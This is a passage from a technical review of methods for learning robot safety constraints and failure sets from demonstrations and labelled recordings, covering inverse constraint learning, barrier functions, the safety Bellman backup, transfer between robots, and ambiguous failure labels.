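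Even ten tasks are far too few to identify a constraint exactly. Kim and colleagues show that this can take as many distinct, optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 40 for ten cells with four moves each. They aim instead for a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint no more than the expert does, up to an error that shrinks with more rounds. The expert doesn't have to be optimal for this. When they added noise to the expert's actions in two simpler tests, the game didn't recover the exact constraint, but its policy earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

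The guarantee holds only if the constraint player can represent the true constraint, and it limits the expected total cost, not the cost at the worst moment. A wrong reward can make the learned constraint too strict or too loose. If the reward omits the expert's liking for the front row, a harmless preference is mistaken for avoidance of danger. If it omits what makes a dangerous shortcut tempting, the policy player never takes the shortcut, so the constraint player never learns to forbid it.

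Kim and colleagues also compared their game with a modified version of Chou and colleagues' method. They replaced the trajectory sampling with reinforcement learning, because sampling was impractical on tasks of this length, and the integer program with regression, because they assume the expert is safe only on average. For a simple limit on the robot's position, the error in the learned constraint was 0.000 for the game and 0.311 for the modified method. Because both steps of the original method were changed, the comparison mainly shows the benefit of repeating the search after each update to the constraint.

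### When nobody knows the reward

Drivers at a junction have different destinations and preferences, and nobody can write down a reward for each of them. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer safety constraints using only safe demonstrations, which don't have to be efficient. They summarise each demonstrated policy by its expected totals of certain features, such as the seconds spent close to another car, and assume that each hidden rule limits a weighted sum of these totals.

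Suppose driver A averages 4 seconds of close following per trip and no speeding, while driver B averages no close following and 6 seconds of speeding. Someone who drives like A on half of their trips and like B on the other half averages 2 seconds of close following and 3 seconds of speeding. Any weighted sum of these two averages is halfway between the sums for A and B, so if A and B both stay within a limit on that sum, the mixed driver does too. A driver who averages 4 seconds of close following and 6 seconds of speeding might exceed a limit that A and B both respect. For example, if (close following)/4 + (speeding)/6 must not exceed 1, A and B are each at the limit with a total of 1, but this driver exceeds it with a total of 2.

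The set of all such mixtures is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations. Let $F(\pi)$ be the list of feature totals for policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ be the demonstrated policies. Then $\pi$ belongs to the hull if

$$F(\pi) = w_1 F(\pi_1) + w_2 F(\pi_2) + \dots + w_k F(\pi_k)$$

for some weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ that are never negative and add up to 1. The mixed driver above has weights of one half each.

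For a new task, the robot looks for the most rewarding policy within this set. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the set is safe, and that no larger set is guaranteed safe without further assumptions. The proof assumes exact feature totals, but estimates from a limited number of trips add some error. A single unsafe demonstration would break the guarantee, because the set would include it.

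Kim and colleagues object that the method only replays what experts have already done, but whether it does depends on the features. If each state is its own feature, the hull contains no policy that visits a new state. With features such as speed and distance, a new manoeuvre can have the same totals as the demonstrated ones. In a simulated junction, Lindner and colleagues learned from left and right turns and then safely drove straight on. The policies needed about 200 demonstrations to also earn a high reward. With fewer, the hull was often so small that the optimiser found no policy inside it, and the car waited safely in front of the junction.

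Other methods infer a reward from the demonstrations and treat the rules as penalties within it. In tests, the resulting drivers usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and following distances when these conflicted with the task. A penalty large enough to enforce a rule in one task can be too small in another.

The hull limits a policy's average behaviour but doesn't determine which individual states are failures, so the safety Bellman backup can't use it as a margin.

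### Training a barrier function directly

Several methods learn a control barrier function from demonstrations without first learning a separate margin. Early versions treated the edge of the region that experts had visited as unsafe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) instead gets its labels from the inverse constraint learning game. It relies on a proof in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) that an ideal version of the game recovers the unsafe set rather than the failure set.

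In place of a reward, Yang and Sibai use a reference controller that performs the task without regard for safety. They run it with a filter based on the current constraint, then train the constraint to separate the resulting states from the expert's. After several rounds of this, they run the controller unfiltered and use the constraint to label each state the controller visits as safe or unsafe. They then train a neural network to represent a barrier function, using these labels and the known dynamics.

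They compared this with ROCBF, a method that labels the edge of the visited region as unsafe, and with a barrier function trained on true labels. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision (or another failure) and the percentage that reached the goal:

| Simulated task | ROCBF | Labels from the game | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot passing an obstacle | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
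| Balancing a pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car passing an obstacle | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Drone avoiding the ground | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The inferred labels worked almost as well as true ones in the three simpler tasks but much less well in the drone task, which has six state dimensions. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that made training faster. Without the shortcut, the drone's collision rate fell to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with true labels.

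These tests also favoured the method, because the demonstrations came from the same reference controller combined with a barrier filter. A human expert would differ from the controller for many reasons besides safety, and Yang and Sibai note that the learned set would then be too cautious. The results are highly sensitive to the threshold that separates safe from unsafe, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the tasks. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing the threshold by testing candidates on validation data. If that means comparing collision rates, someone still has to recognise a collision, and the demonstrations were supposed to provide that knowledge.

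*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) removes the reference controller and uses only the expert's states, not the actions. A policy learns to imitate the expert while a barrier function learns to score the expert's states as safe and the policy's states as unsafe. The paper reports fewer collisions than standard imitation methods in simulation, and the method drove a real robot around obstacle layouts not used in training. The labelling is crude because a policy that imitates the expert well visits mostly safe states, which the method still labels as unsafe. In the paper's test without obstacles, "unsafe" meant only that the expert had not visited a state.

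Adding a few recorded failures makes the labels more reliable. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) labels states from successful runs as safe and collision states as unsafe, but leaves the last moments before a collision unlabelled, since the robot might still have been able to escape. During training, the method labels such a state safe if the best available action leads to a state that the current barrier function scores as safe and that resembles the training data, and unsafe otherwise. The first condition works like the safety Bellman backup, and the second prevents the method from relying on the barrier function where there is no data.

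The training data came from driving a wheeled robot by hand around pedestrians for 40 minutes, including about 25 minutes of runs that ended in failure. The resulting filter succeeded in 28 of 30 test runs, compared with 14 for a standard neural barrier function trained offline and 26 for a widely used navigation program. The small lead over the navigation program could easily be chance. The lead over the standard barrier function is too large to be chance, but the two methods also train the barrier condition differently, so the new labels may not explain all of it. In the two failed runs, pedestrians moved in ways unlike those in the training data.

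Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train the filter to steer away from unfamiliar situations as well as unsafe states. They report better safety than earlier methods with little effect on the task. This deliberately restores some of the caution that the multi-task game is meant to remove, because the filter also keeps the robot out of safe states that nobody recorded.

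## Do demonstrations reveal the failure set or the states doomed to reach it?

On the ten-cell counter, the mug stayed wherever the person left it, so the failure set and the unsafe set were the same. The two sets differ on the wet counter, where the mug slides through states 3 and 4 and onto the floor in state 5. A person who wants the mug as far along the wet counter as possible without dropping it always stops at state 2. The learner's data then contains no visits to states 3, 4 or 5, although the person wanted to avoid only state 5.

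Qadri and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the unsafe set, which depends on the robot that gave the demonstrations.

### Two constraints with the same solutions

Their lemma compares two experts with the same robot and objective. One must never enter the failure set, and the other must never enter the unsafe set.

- A policy that never enters the failure set never enters the unsafe set either, because failure would then be unavoidable.
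- A policy that never enters the unsafe set never enters the failure set, because the unsafe set contains it.

Both experts therefore choose from the same policies, so the same policy is best for both. Because this holds for every objective, demonstrations of more tasks can't reveal which of the two sets an expert was avoiding.

The first step assumes that a demonstration lasts long enough for a doomed robot to fail. If the recording stops while the mug is still sliding, the demonstration can end in a doomed state without showing a failure. Qadri and colleagues count a state as unsafe if the worst possible disturbance would make the robot fail, so an expert who meets only mild wind might also pass through an unsafe state without failing.

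The integer program of Chou and colleagues has the same ambiguity. Pushing the mug beyond state 2 would take it through states 3, 4 and 5, so the program requires $O_3 + O_4 + O_5 \ge 1$. Seven sets satisfy this, including the failure set {5} and the unsafe set {3, 4, 5}, so the solver can't prove that any particular one of these states is forbidden. It also doesn't label a doomed state a failure, because the true failure set is always among the possible solutions and the solver reports only what all the solutions share.

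That protection depends on knowing the dynamics. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) instead uses a dynamics model learned from the demonstrations. If such a model wrongly predicted that the robot could stop the mug in state 3, stopping there would look like a better option that the person had turned down, and the learner would conclude that state 3 was itself a failure. This mistake is plausible because safe demonstrations contain no data from the wet patch. The paper analyses how errors in the dynamics model affect the recovered constraint when the constraint's mathematical form is known.

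### What the ideal classifier learns

The lemma shows that demonstrations can't separate the two sets, and the theorem shows which one the constraint game finds. Qadri and colleagues analyse a single round of the game, in which a classifier learns to separate the learner's states from the expert's. Both the learner and the expert maximise the task reward plus an *entropy* bonus, which rewards them for varying their actions. The argument has four steps:

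1. The learner starts with no constraint. The entropy bonus makes it try everything occasionally, so it visits every state, including failures.
2. The expert never enters the failure set, so by the lemma it never enters the unsafe set. It visits every other state at least occasionally, again because of the entropy bonus.
3. Let $\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)$ and $\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)$ be the shares of time that the two spend in state $s$. With unlimited data, the best classifier gives each state the score
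$$c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}.$$
4. In the unsafe set, the expert's share is zero and the learner's is not, so the score is infinite. Everywhere else both shares are positive, so the score is finite.

The states with an infinite score are therefore exactly the unsafe set. With invented visiting times for the mug, the scores would be:

| State | Learner's share of time | Expert's share of time | Score |
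|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dry | 30% | 50% | −0.51 |
| 2, dry | 20% | 50% | −0.92 |
| 3, wet | 5% | 0% | infinite |
| 4, wet | 5% | 0% | infinite |
| 5, floor | 40% | 0% | infinite |

The classifier treats the wet patch and the floor alike. Nobody gave it a model of how the mug slides, but the expert's choices already reflect the sliding. Qadri and colleagues point out that the method can therefore compute an unsafe set without anyone specifying the failure set. They compare the result to a learned value function, which is more useful than a learned reward for planning on the same robot but harder to reuse on a different one.

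### Safe states that nobody visited

Real experts don't visit every safe state. A state gets an infinite score if the learner visits it and the expert doesn't, so the learned set contains the unsafe set plus every safe state missing from the demonstrations. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. Their remedy is again to combine demonstrations from many tasks.

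Yang and Sibai show that poor coverage can make a learned constraint forbid safe states. Their point robot had to cross a square with a round obstacle at its centre. All 150 demonstrations started and ended on roughly opposite sides of the square, so the routes were concentrated around the obstacle. The learned constraint correctly forbade the obstacle, but it also forbade safe regions far from it.

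More demonstrations don't always fix this, because some safe states may be impossible to reach safely. Suppose a hot plate spans the whole width of a counter, and the failure is the mug touching it. The far side is safe, but a person who starts on the near side can't slide the mug there without crossing the plate, so the classifier marks the far side as forbidden. This doesn't affect a robot that also starts on the near side, but if a robot started on the far side, every state it could safely reach would be forbidden. The theorem therefore also requires that the expert can safely reach every safe state from its starting points.

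The assumption of a perfect solver hides another problem. A real network can't output infinity, so someone has to choose a finite threshold, and a rarely visited safe state can then look like one that the expert never visited. Yang and Sibai train their constraint towards 1 on the learner's states and −1 on the expert's, using a squared error. If a state appears $n_L$ times in the learner's data and $n_E$ times in the expert's, the best output is

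$$\frac{n_L - n_E}{n_L + n_E}.$$

This score exceeds their threshold of 0.6 when $n_L$ is more than four times $n_E$. A state that the expert visited safely 10 times and the learner visited 50 times would score 0.67 and count as unsafe.

### An agile car and a sluggish car

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car, described by two position variables and a heading, that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car moves forward at 0.6 by default, and the controller can change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 each in the agile version, or 0.7 each in the sluggish one. A disturbance can push the car by up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally.

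The agile car can reverse at up to 0.9, just enough to back away from the obstacle against the strongest push. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so a strong push can force it into a collision if it is close to the obstacle and facing it. Its unsafe set therefore extends well beyond the obstacle.

The demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning with full knowledge of the obstacle. For each car, the researchers collected demonstrations for about 200 pairs of start and goal positions, ran the multi-task constraint game on them, and compared the learned constraint with the true unsafe set, computed on a grid of 8 million points. The learned sets looked similar to the true ones, and the sluggish car's set was larger among both the learned and the true sets.

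The main evidence for this match is visual. Qadri and colleagues also report accuracy, precision, recall and F1 scores over three training runs, but according to the caption, these compare the learned set with the failure set. A learned set that extends beyond the obstacle could also reflect gaps in the demonstrations, especially for the sluggish car, whose experts have to keep further away. The researchers attribute the classification errors to limited coverage. They stopped at about 200 tasks because each one requires training a full policy inside the game.

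The agile car also helps explain why people might assume the method recovers the failure set. If a robot can stop or turn away almost instantly, nearly every state outside the failure set is safe, so the failure set is almost identical to the set of states doomed to reach it. Qadri and colleagues say earlier work on constraint learning commonly used agile systems like this. Yang and Sibai's point robot is an extreme case. It can stop instantly anywhere, so its unsafe set is exactly the obstacle.

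### Putting the learned set into the backup

The safety Bellman backup is meant to take a margin that is negative on the failure set. If the margin is negative on the learned unsafe set instead, the backup returns that same unsafe set, as long as the robot is the same. From any state outside the set, the robot can avoid failure forever, and doing so keeps it outside the set, so the backup has no states to add.

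The learned set also removes the error caused by discounting. In the first mug example, a discount factor of 0.6 gave state 3 a positive value because its margin was positive. If the margin is −1 in states 3, 4 and 5, their values are negative for any discount factor, because the discounted value is never higher than the present margin.

In principle, a filter on the same robot could use the learned set directly and skip the backup, but the backup also provides a fallback policy. However, the backup can make mistakes in the learned set worse. If the set wrongly includes a safe region that no demonstrator visited, the backup also marks as unsafe every state from which the robot can't avoid that region.

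### Moving the learned set to another robot

Suppose a second robot can stop the mug on the wet patch. Its true unsafe set contains only state 5, but the constraint learned from the first robot also forbids states 3 and 4. If the goal is a tray in state 4, the learned constraint prevents the second robot from doing a task it could do safely.

A constraint learned from the second robot contains only state 5. Using it directly as the first robot's unsafe set would be dangerous because the filter would let the first robot push the mug onto the wet patch. Running the backup with the first robot's dynamics fixes this by adding states 3 and 4.

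More generally, let $U_B(X)$ be the set of states from which robot $B$ can't avoid the set $X$. If robot $A$ gave the demonstrations, the backup for robot $B$ computes $U_B(U_A(F))$, where $F$ is the failure set. Since $U_A(F)$ contains $F$, the result always contains the correct set $U_B(F)$. An exact learned set can therefore make the new robot too cautious but never unsafe, as long as someone reruns the backup:

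| Robots | Learned set used directly | After the backup for the new robot |
|---|---|---|
| Same robot | Correct | Correct |
| From a more agile robot to one with fewer options | Misses doomed states | Correct |
| From a less agile robot to one with more options | Too cautious | Too cautious |
| Each robot can do something the other can't | Can miss some doomed states and forbid some safe ones | Can be too cautious |

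The second row differs from Qadri and colleagues' argument that a constraint learned on a moderately agile robot makes a less agile one too cautious. They also assume that the less agile robot's unsafe set contains the other robot's. From any state outside its own unsafe set, the less agile robot can stay outside that set forever, so it can also avoid the smaller set within it. The backup therefore gives exactly the right answer.

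A less agile robot can become too cautious only if it can do something that the other robot can't. Suppose a counter has a soapy patch and a greasy patch, both sloping towards the edge. Robot A can stop a mug on grease but not on soap. Robot B is slower overall, but its gripper works on soap and not on grease. The constraint learned from robot A forbids the soap and the floor. The backup for robot B correctly adds the grease but also keeps the soap, which robot B could handle.

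Qadri and colleagues support these cases only with mathematical arguments. They didn't transfer a learned constraint from one of their cars to the other.

An earlier experiment seems to show that constraints transfer well. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of a region behind a fixed line. The researchers transferred the constraint to a simple point robot and to a copy of the four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Both learned to perform as well as an expert without breaking the rule. Constraints learned by two simpler methods also prevented violations after transfer, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint.

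The choice of inputs probably helped the constraint transfer to the point robot. For that transfer, the constraint network took only the robot's position as input, because the rest of the state was specific to the four-legged body. (The copy with two disabled legs has the same state variables as the original, so it didn't need this restriction.) A network given only position can't forbid a state on the basis of speed. It counts a spot just in front of the line as safe if the expert ever stood there, even if a robot running through it would be doomed. Leaving out speed therefore moves the learned set closer to the failure set. Qadri and colleagues likewise suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics. But someone has to know which features define the failure, and those are hard to identify for spilled candy.

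### Why frame labels transfer more easily

Frame labels mark only what has already happened, so the failure set doesn't depend on the robot's abilities. We can reuse the labels for another arm by rerunning the backup with that arm's dynamics. The result is neither too cautious nor too permissive if the labels are right and the classifier still works on images of the new arm. This advantage disappears if labellers mark states they think are beyond recovery, as they did for Park and colleagues' planner.

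*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) makes a similar distinction, sharing learned predictions between robots but keeping stopping distance, footprint and joint limits separate for each one. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) suggests that general rules, such as treating fragile objects carefully, may transfer more readily than physical constraints. But some failures depend on the robot's body. A wide robot hits a door frame at a position where a narrow one passes through, so a failure set defined by the robot's position has to change with its width.

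*CrossSafe* gives some evidence of what happens when a value function is transferred to a new robot instead. Tabbara and colleagues trained five filters, each on a different robot, with the same definition of a collision. The average collision rate was 37.6% when each filter ran on its own robot, 54.4% when it ran on the other four robots, and 64.1% without a filter. The filters had a description of each new robot's links and joints, but they still lost most of their benefit. The results varied widely between robots, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

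If both robots' dynamics are known, the old robot's safe set can be adjusted for the new one without recomputing it from scratch. In *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) match each state of the new robot to the closest state of the old one, then subtract a penalty that grows with the mismatch from the old barrier function's value there. They demonstrate this on a four-rotor drone, using a barrier function from a much simpler model of motion. Because the penalty is never negative, the method can add caution for the new robot but can't remove caution it doesn't need.

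### Recovering the failure set from several robots

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set by collecting demonstrations on robots with different dynamics, learning a constraint for each robot, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. In the example with two patches, robot A's constraint forbids the soap and the floor, while robot B's forbids the grease and the floor. Only the floor is in both, so the intersection is exactly the failure set.

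This works because the two robots have different strengths. If one robot can do everything the others can, its unsafe set lies inside all of theirs, and the ideal intersection is that robot's own set. Adding a hundred sluggish cars to one agile car would make no difference in theory. With real demonstrations they might still help, because a safe state is removed from the intersection if any one robot's expert visited it.

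A state that is doomed for every robot stays in the intersection, whichever robots are chosen. A mug in mid-air, for example, would stay unless one of the robots could catch it. Taking the intersection also makes false-safe errors more common, because it leaves out any failure that even one constraint misses. If five learned constraints each miss 5% of true failures independently, their intersection misses about 23%.

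Nobody appears to have tested the proposal. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recovers an obstacle itself from a robot's behaviour, but with much more information. The observer knows the robot's dynamics, the form of its barrier filter, the obstacle's size and shape, and both the action the robot planned and the one it took. The direction of the correction shows which way the obstacle lies, and the barrier condition then gives the distance. Unlike the lemma's expert, this robot starts to react before failure is close, and it follows a known rule that depends on the obstacle's position, whereas a person's demonstrations come with no such rule.

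## What if it is unclear whether, or when, a failure occurred?

Labelled images can separate the failure set from the states doomed to reach it, which demonstrations can't do. But this only works if the labeller can tell which frames show a failure. Four things can get in the way:

| Source of ambiguity | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred boundary | A block has tilted, but nobody has decided how far it must tilt to count as fallen | Choosing a cutoff |
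| Unclear timing | The gripper lets go seconds before any spill is visible | Defining when a failure begins |
| Hidden cause | A hot pan looks the same as a cool one | Another sensor |
| Disagreement | Two people watch the same clip and only one sees a failure | Clearer instructions or more annotators, but not always |

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because different labels can lead to the same unsafe set.

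### Labelling a doomed state as failed

In the mug example, the mug slides through states 3 and 4 onto the floor in state 5. Suppose labellers can't agree on when the mug "has fallen". The undiscounted backup gives these results:

| States labelled as failures | Resulting unsafe set |
|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 3, 4, 5 |
| 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Labelling a doomed state as failed changes nothing, because a robot that can avoid failure forever never has to enter a doomed state. But the robot can still hold the mug in state 2, so labelling that state as failed would forbid a safe one. If the goal were a tray in state 2, the robot could never deliver the mug.

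Labelling doomed states as failures early even helps when the backup is discounted. With margins of 1 and −1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the filter gives 13 steps of warning before the first frame labelled as a failure. Also labelling the last five doomed steps as failures increases the warning before the real failure to 18 steps. But the labels then depend on this robot's abilities, as a constraint learned from demonstrations does.

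Late labels can be harmless too. If someone marks a spill half a second after the first piece of candy lands, the frames in between still lead only to frames labelled as failures, so the undiscounted backup marks them unsafe anyway. A late label can matter when a hand brushes a hot pan and pulls away, because a missed frame may be the only evidence of the failure.

By the same reasoning, the exact cutoff for failure sometimes doesn't matter. Nakamura and colleagues counted a block as fallen once it was less than about 57 degrees from the ground. A block twice as tall as it is wide, tilted slowly and then released, topples once it leans more than about 27 degrees from upright, which is 63 degrees from the ground. By the time it reaches the cutoff, it will fall unless the arm can catch it. If the arm can't, any cutoff between 63 degrees and flat gives the same unsafe set. A cube topples only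 beyond a lean of 45 degrees, so the same cutoff would count it as fallen at a lean of 33 degrees, when it would still rock back if released.

For other boundaries, the choice of cutoff changes the result. Kim and colleagues, who built the filter for overheating wax, also tested a robot that tilts a bottle of rice. They counted a spill as a failure only when more than five grains were visible outside the bottle. One spilled grain doesn't force five more to follow, so cutoffs of one grain and five grains give different unsafe sets. Physics doesn't determine the right cutoff, so someone has to decide how much spilled rice is acceptable.

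### When does a failure begin?

*ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) dates a failure to the earliest deviation after which the robot never returns to a course that completes the task. In one example, a gripper releases too early at 13.7 seconds, while the scene still looks normal, and the spill becomes visible only at 16.4 seconds. The paper dates this failure to 13.7 seconds.

For the backup, the failure in this example is the spill, and 13.7 seconds is at best the moment when it became unavoidable. If the arm couldn't have caught the object again, marking the failure that early is harmless. But the rule is based only on what the robot did, while the unsafe set depends on whether it could have recovered. If a robot drifts to the wrong side of the table and never comes back, the rule gives an onset even if the robot could have turned round at any time. Labelling the frames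 from that onset onward as failures would forbid recoverable states.

Other datasets mark recoverable states on purpose. The instructions in *FailPatch* (2026) are to mark the first visible mistake or wrong commitment, before the episode becomes irreversible. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), which studies how robots recover from mistakes, dates a failure to the first observable deviation that the robot's action causes. It also marks a later phase that starts once the failed state is stable. For a toppled cup, this phase is closer to what the backup needs.

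People who supervise a robot produce another kind of label. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person only has to stop the robot when the situation becomes unsafe. This is easier than taking over the controls, but the person must judge what the robot can still avoid, which the backup would otherwise determine.

Forcing an answer when the moment of failure is unclear hides the uncertainty. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) to date each failure to a tenth of a second, and instructs it to give its best estimate if the moment is mildly ambiguous. The resulting data doesn't distinguish these guesses from clear observations.

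### From one label per trajectory to a score per step

We can avoid the timing question by asking only whether a whole recording was acceptable. The learner then has to work out which steps made a recording unacceptable. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that copying a failed recording's label to every step works poorly, because it marks the normal steps before the failure as failures. They instead train a detector to score the most suspicious step of a failed recording higher than the most suspicious step of a successful one.

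Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, divide the blame using probabilities. They assume that a violation can't be undone, so a recording that has become unacceptable stays unacceptable. Let $P_t$ be the estimated probability that no violation has happened by step $t$, with $P_0 = 1$. Then

$$P_T = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T, \qquad \text{where } p_t = \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}.$$

Each factor $p_t$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much step $t$ reduces the chance that the recording is still acceptable. A neural network predicts the factors and is trained so that their product matches the label for the whole recording.

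Suppose the estimates after four steps with the candy bag are 0.99, 0.98, 0.05 and 0.05. The factors are 0.99, 0.99, 0.05 and 1, so step 3 accounts for nearly all of the drop. Low and colleagues turn each factor into a cost, $-\ln p_t$, which gives about 0.01, 0.01, 2.98 and 0. Reinforcement learning then keeps the average total cost below $-\ln d$, where $d$ is the desired share of acceptable trajectories, so the limit is about 0.105 for $d = 0.9$. Meeting this limit guarantees an average estimated probability of at least 0.9, although the estimates themselves can be wrong.

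One label per recording constrains only the product across steps, so it fits a failure at step 3 as well as one at step 9. The network has to find the right step by comparing recordings, since a step that is common in acceptable recordings is unlikely to be the cause. Labels on partial recordings help more. If a recording is acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40. When Low and colleagues used only one label at the end of each recording, with 5,000 recordings per task, the average true cost exceeded the limit of 25 on two of four simulated tasks, reaching 50.8 on one.

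These step costs can't be used directly as a margin, because a margin has to stay negative for as long as the failure lasts. In the candy example, the cost falls back to zero at step 4 because that step makes nothing worse, even though the candy is still on the table. The running product $P_t$ stays low, so $P_t - 0.5$ would have the right sign throughout, but Low and colleagues don't test it as a margin. Using it this way would also require a latent state that summarises the recording so far, because $P_t$ depends on the past.

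To see how the method copes with wrong labels, they flipped a random share of them, with 1,000 labelled trajectories per task. The table shows the average true cost, which should stay at or below 25, and the change in task reward at the highest noise level:

| Simulated task | 0% flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% | Reward at 20%, compared with 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 | −7% |
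| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 | −37% |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 | −19% |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 | −8% |

Low and colleagues conclude that noise makes the robot more cautious, and that cost rises only at the highest noise rate, and then modestly. The results for AntRun and CarRun fit that description well, but those for Hopper, a one-legged robot, do not. Hopper's cost was over the limit with only 5% of labels flipped and nearly twice the limit at 20%. The averages are rough because results varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 55.2 for Hopper at 20%.

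Random flips are also easier to learn from than real ambiguity. If errors are spread evenly, correct labels on similar recordings can outweigh them. But people make errors where the evidence is unclear, and may all make the same one. A small test with human labels is therefore useful, though the judgement was easy. One person labelled whether a simulated two-legged robot fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled recordings, the robot stayed up in 66.7% of test runs, compared with 50.0% and 33.3% for two other methods.

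### A gradual label or a step?

A label can also change gradually over a recording. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) study a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches in six stages. Imitation learning does not give the robot a measure of its progress, so they train a separate network to score each frame. In a successful recording of $N$ frames, frame $k$ (counting from 0) gets the label $\gamma^{N-1-k}$, which rises to 1 at the last frame. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and two frames per second, the labels for a typical 73-second recording start at 0.23.

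For a failed recording, a person marks only the stage that went wrong. Let $k_{\text{fail}}$ be the frame where that stage begins, which they estimate by treating all six stages as equally long. The labels are

$$v_k = \begin{cases} \gamma^{N-1-k} & \text{if } k \le k_{\text{fail}}, \\ v_{k_{\text{fail}}}\,\gamma^{\,k-k_{\text{fail}}} & \text{if } k > k_{\text{fail}}. \end{cases}$$

The label follows the success curve until the failing stage begins and then decays, because the images up to that point show a robot working normally. Labeling every frame of a failed recording zero would be simpler, but the network would then learn that an ordinary first frame predicts failure.

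These labels measure progress, so they can't mark a failure set. If the robot fails at the fifth stage of a 73-second recording, the label peaks at about 0.62 and falls to 0.38 by the end. That final value is still higher than the 0.23 at the start of a perfect recording, so no threshold separates failed frames from good ones.

Sa and colleagues say that gradual labels suit a critic, while a safety filter needs labels that change abruptly when a mistake begins. Their critic compares the values of nearby frames to weight each frame in further training of the robot's policy. Their "safety filter" only alerts an operator. A barrier-type filter, which compares actions, needs both a correct boundary and a gradual margin on either side of it, so it doesn't fit neatly into either case.

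They therefore give the network a second output, trained on labels that are 0 during a mistake and 1 otherwise. Some of these labels need no extra labelling work, because they come from a station where an operator can take over the controls. Because people react late, Sa and colleagues mark each mistake as starting 1.5 seconds before the takeover. They exclude the preceding 3.5 seconds when training this output, since it is unclear whether the mistake had begun by then. On 24 recordings kept for testing, adding the takeover labels raised the share of mistakes flagged before the operator reacted from 35% to 95%, with false alarms on 5% of frames in both cases. The test measures agreement with the operators' decisions, because the takeovers also define what counts as a mistake.

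Takeover labels are useful for an alarm but would be risky in a safety Bellman backup. The operator usually fixes the problem with the same robot arms, which shows that the situation was recoverable. Labelling those frames as failures repeats the error of labelling state 2 as a failure in the mug example.

### When the camera can't show the cause

The labels for the wax experiment were clear. An infrared camera measured the temperature, and anything above 72 °C counted as a failure. The ambiguity arose when the robot had only an ordinary camera, because hot and cool wax often look alike. Kim and colleagues call this an *estimation gap*. (They first released the study as *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*.)

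To measure the gap, they ask how much an image reduces uncertainty about the label. Let $Y$ be the safety label and $X$ the image. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains afterwards. The share of uncertainty that the image removes is

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

They estimate a lower bound on this share by training a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output and checking how well its probabilities fit the true labels. By this estimate, the ordinary camera removed 22% of the uncertainty and the infrared camera 80%. Plain accuracy would have made this difference look much smaller, since the classifier was right on 87% of the ordinary camera's images. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on failures and on safe frames, was only 0.63, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

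An infrared camera on every robot would solve the problem, but Kim and colleagues also tried using one only during training. Their world model received ordinary images and had to predict the infrared images as well. They measured how close the wax was to overheating by its brightness in the infrared image, where 0.75 meant failure:

| World model | Uncertainty removed | Pan lifted in time | Brightness when the filter stepped in |
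|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera only | 22% | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Ordinary camera, trained to predict infrared | 15% | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Both cameras on the robot | 85% | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

The extra training corrected the robot's response, because the fallback policy had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating. But the images still didn't show how hot the wax was, so the filter stepped in earlier than it needed to and at widely varying temperatures.

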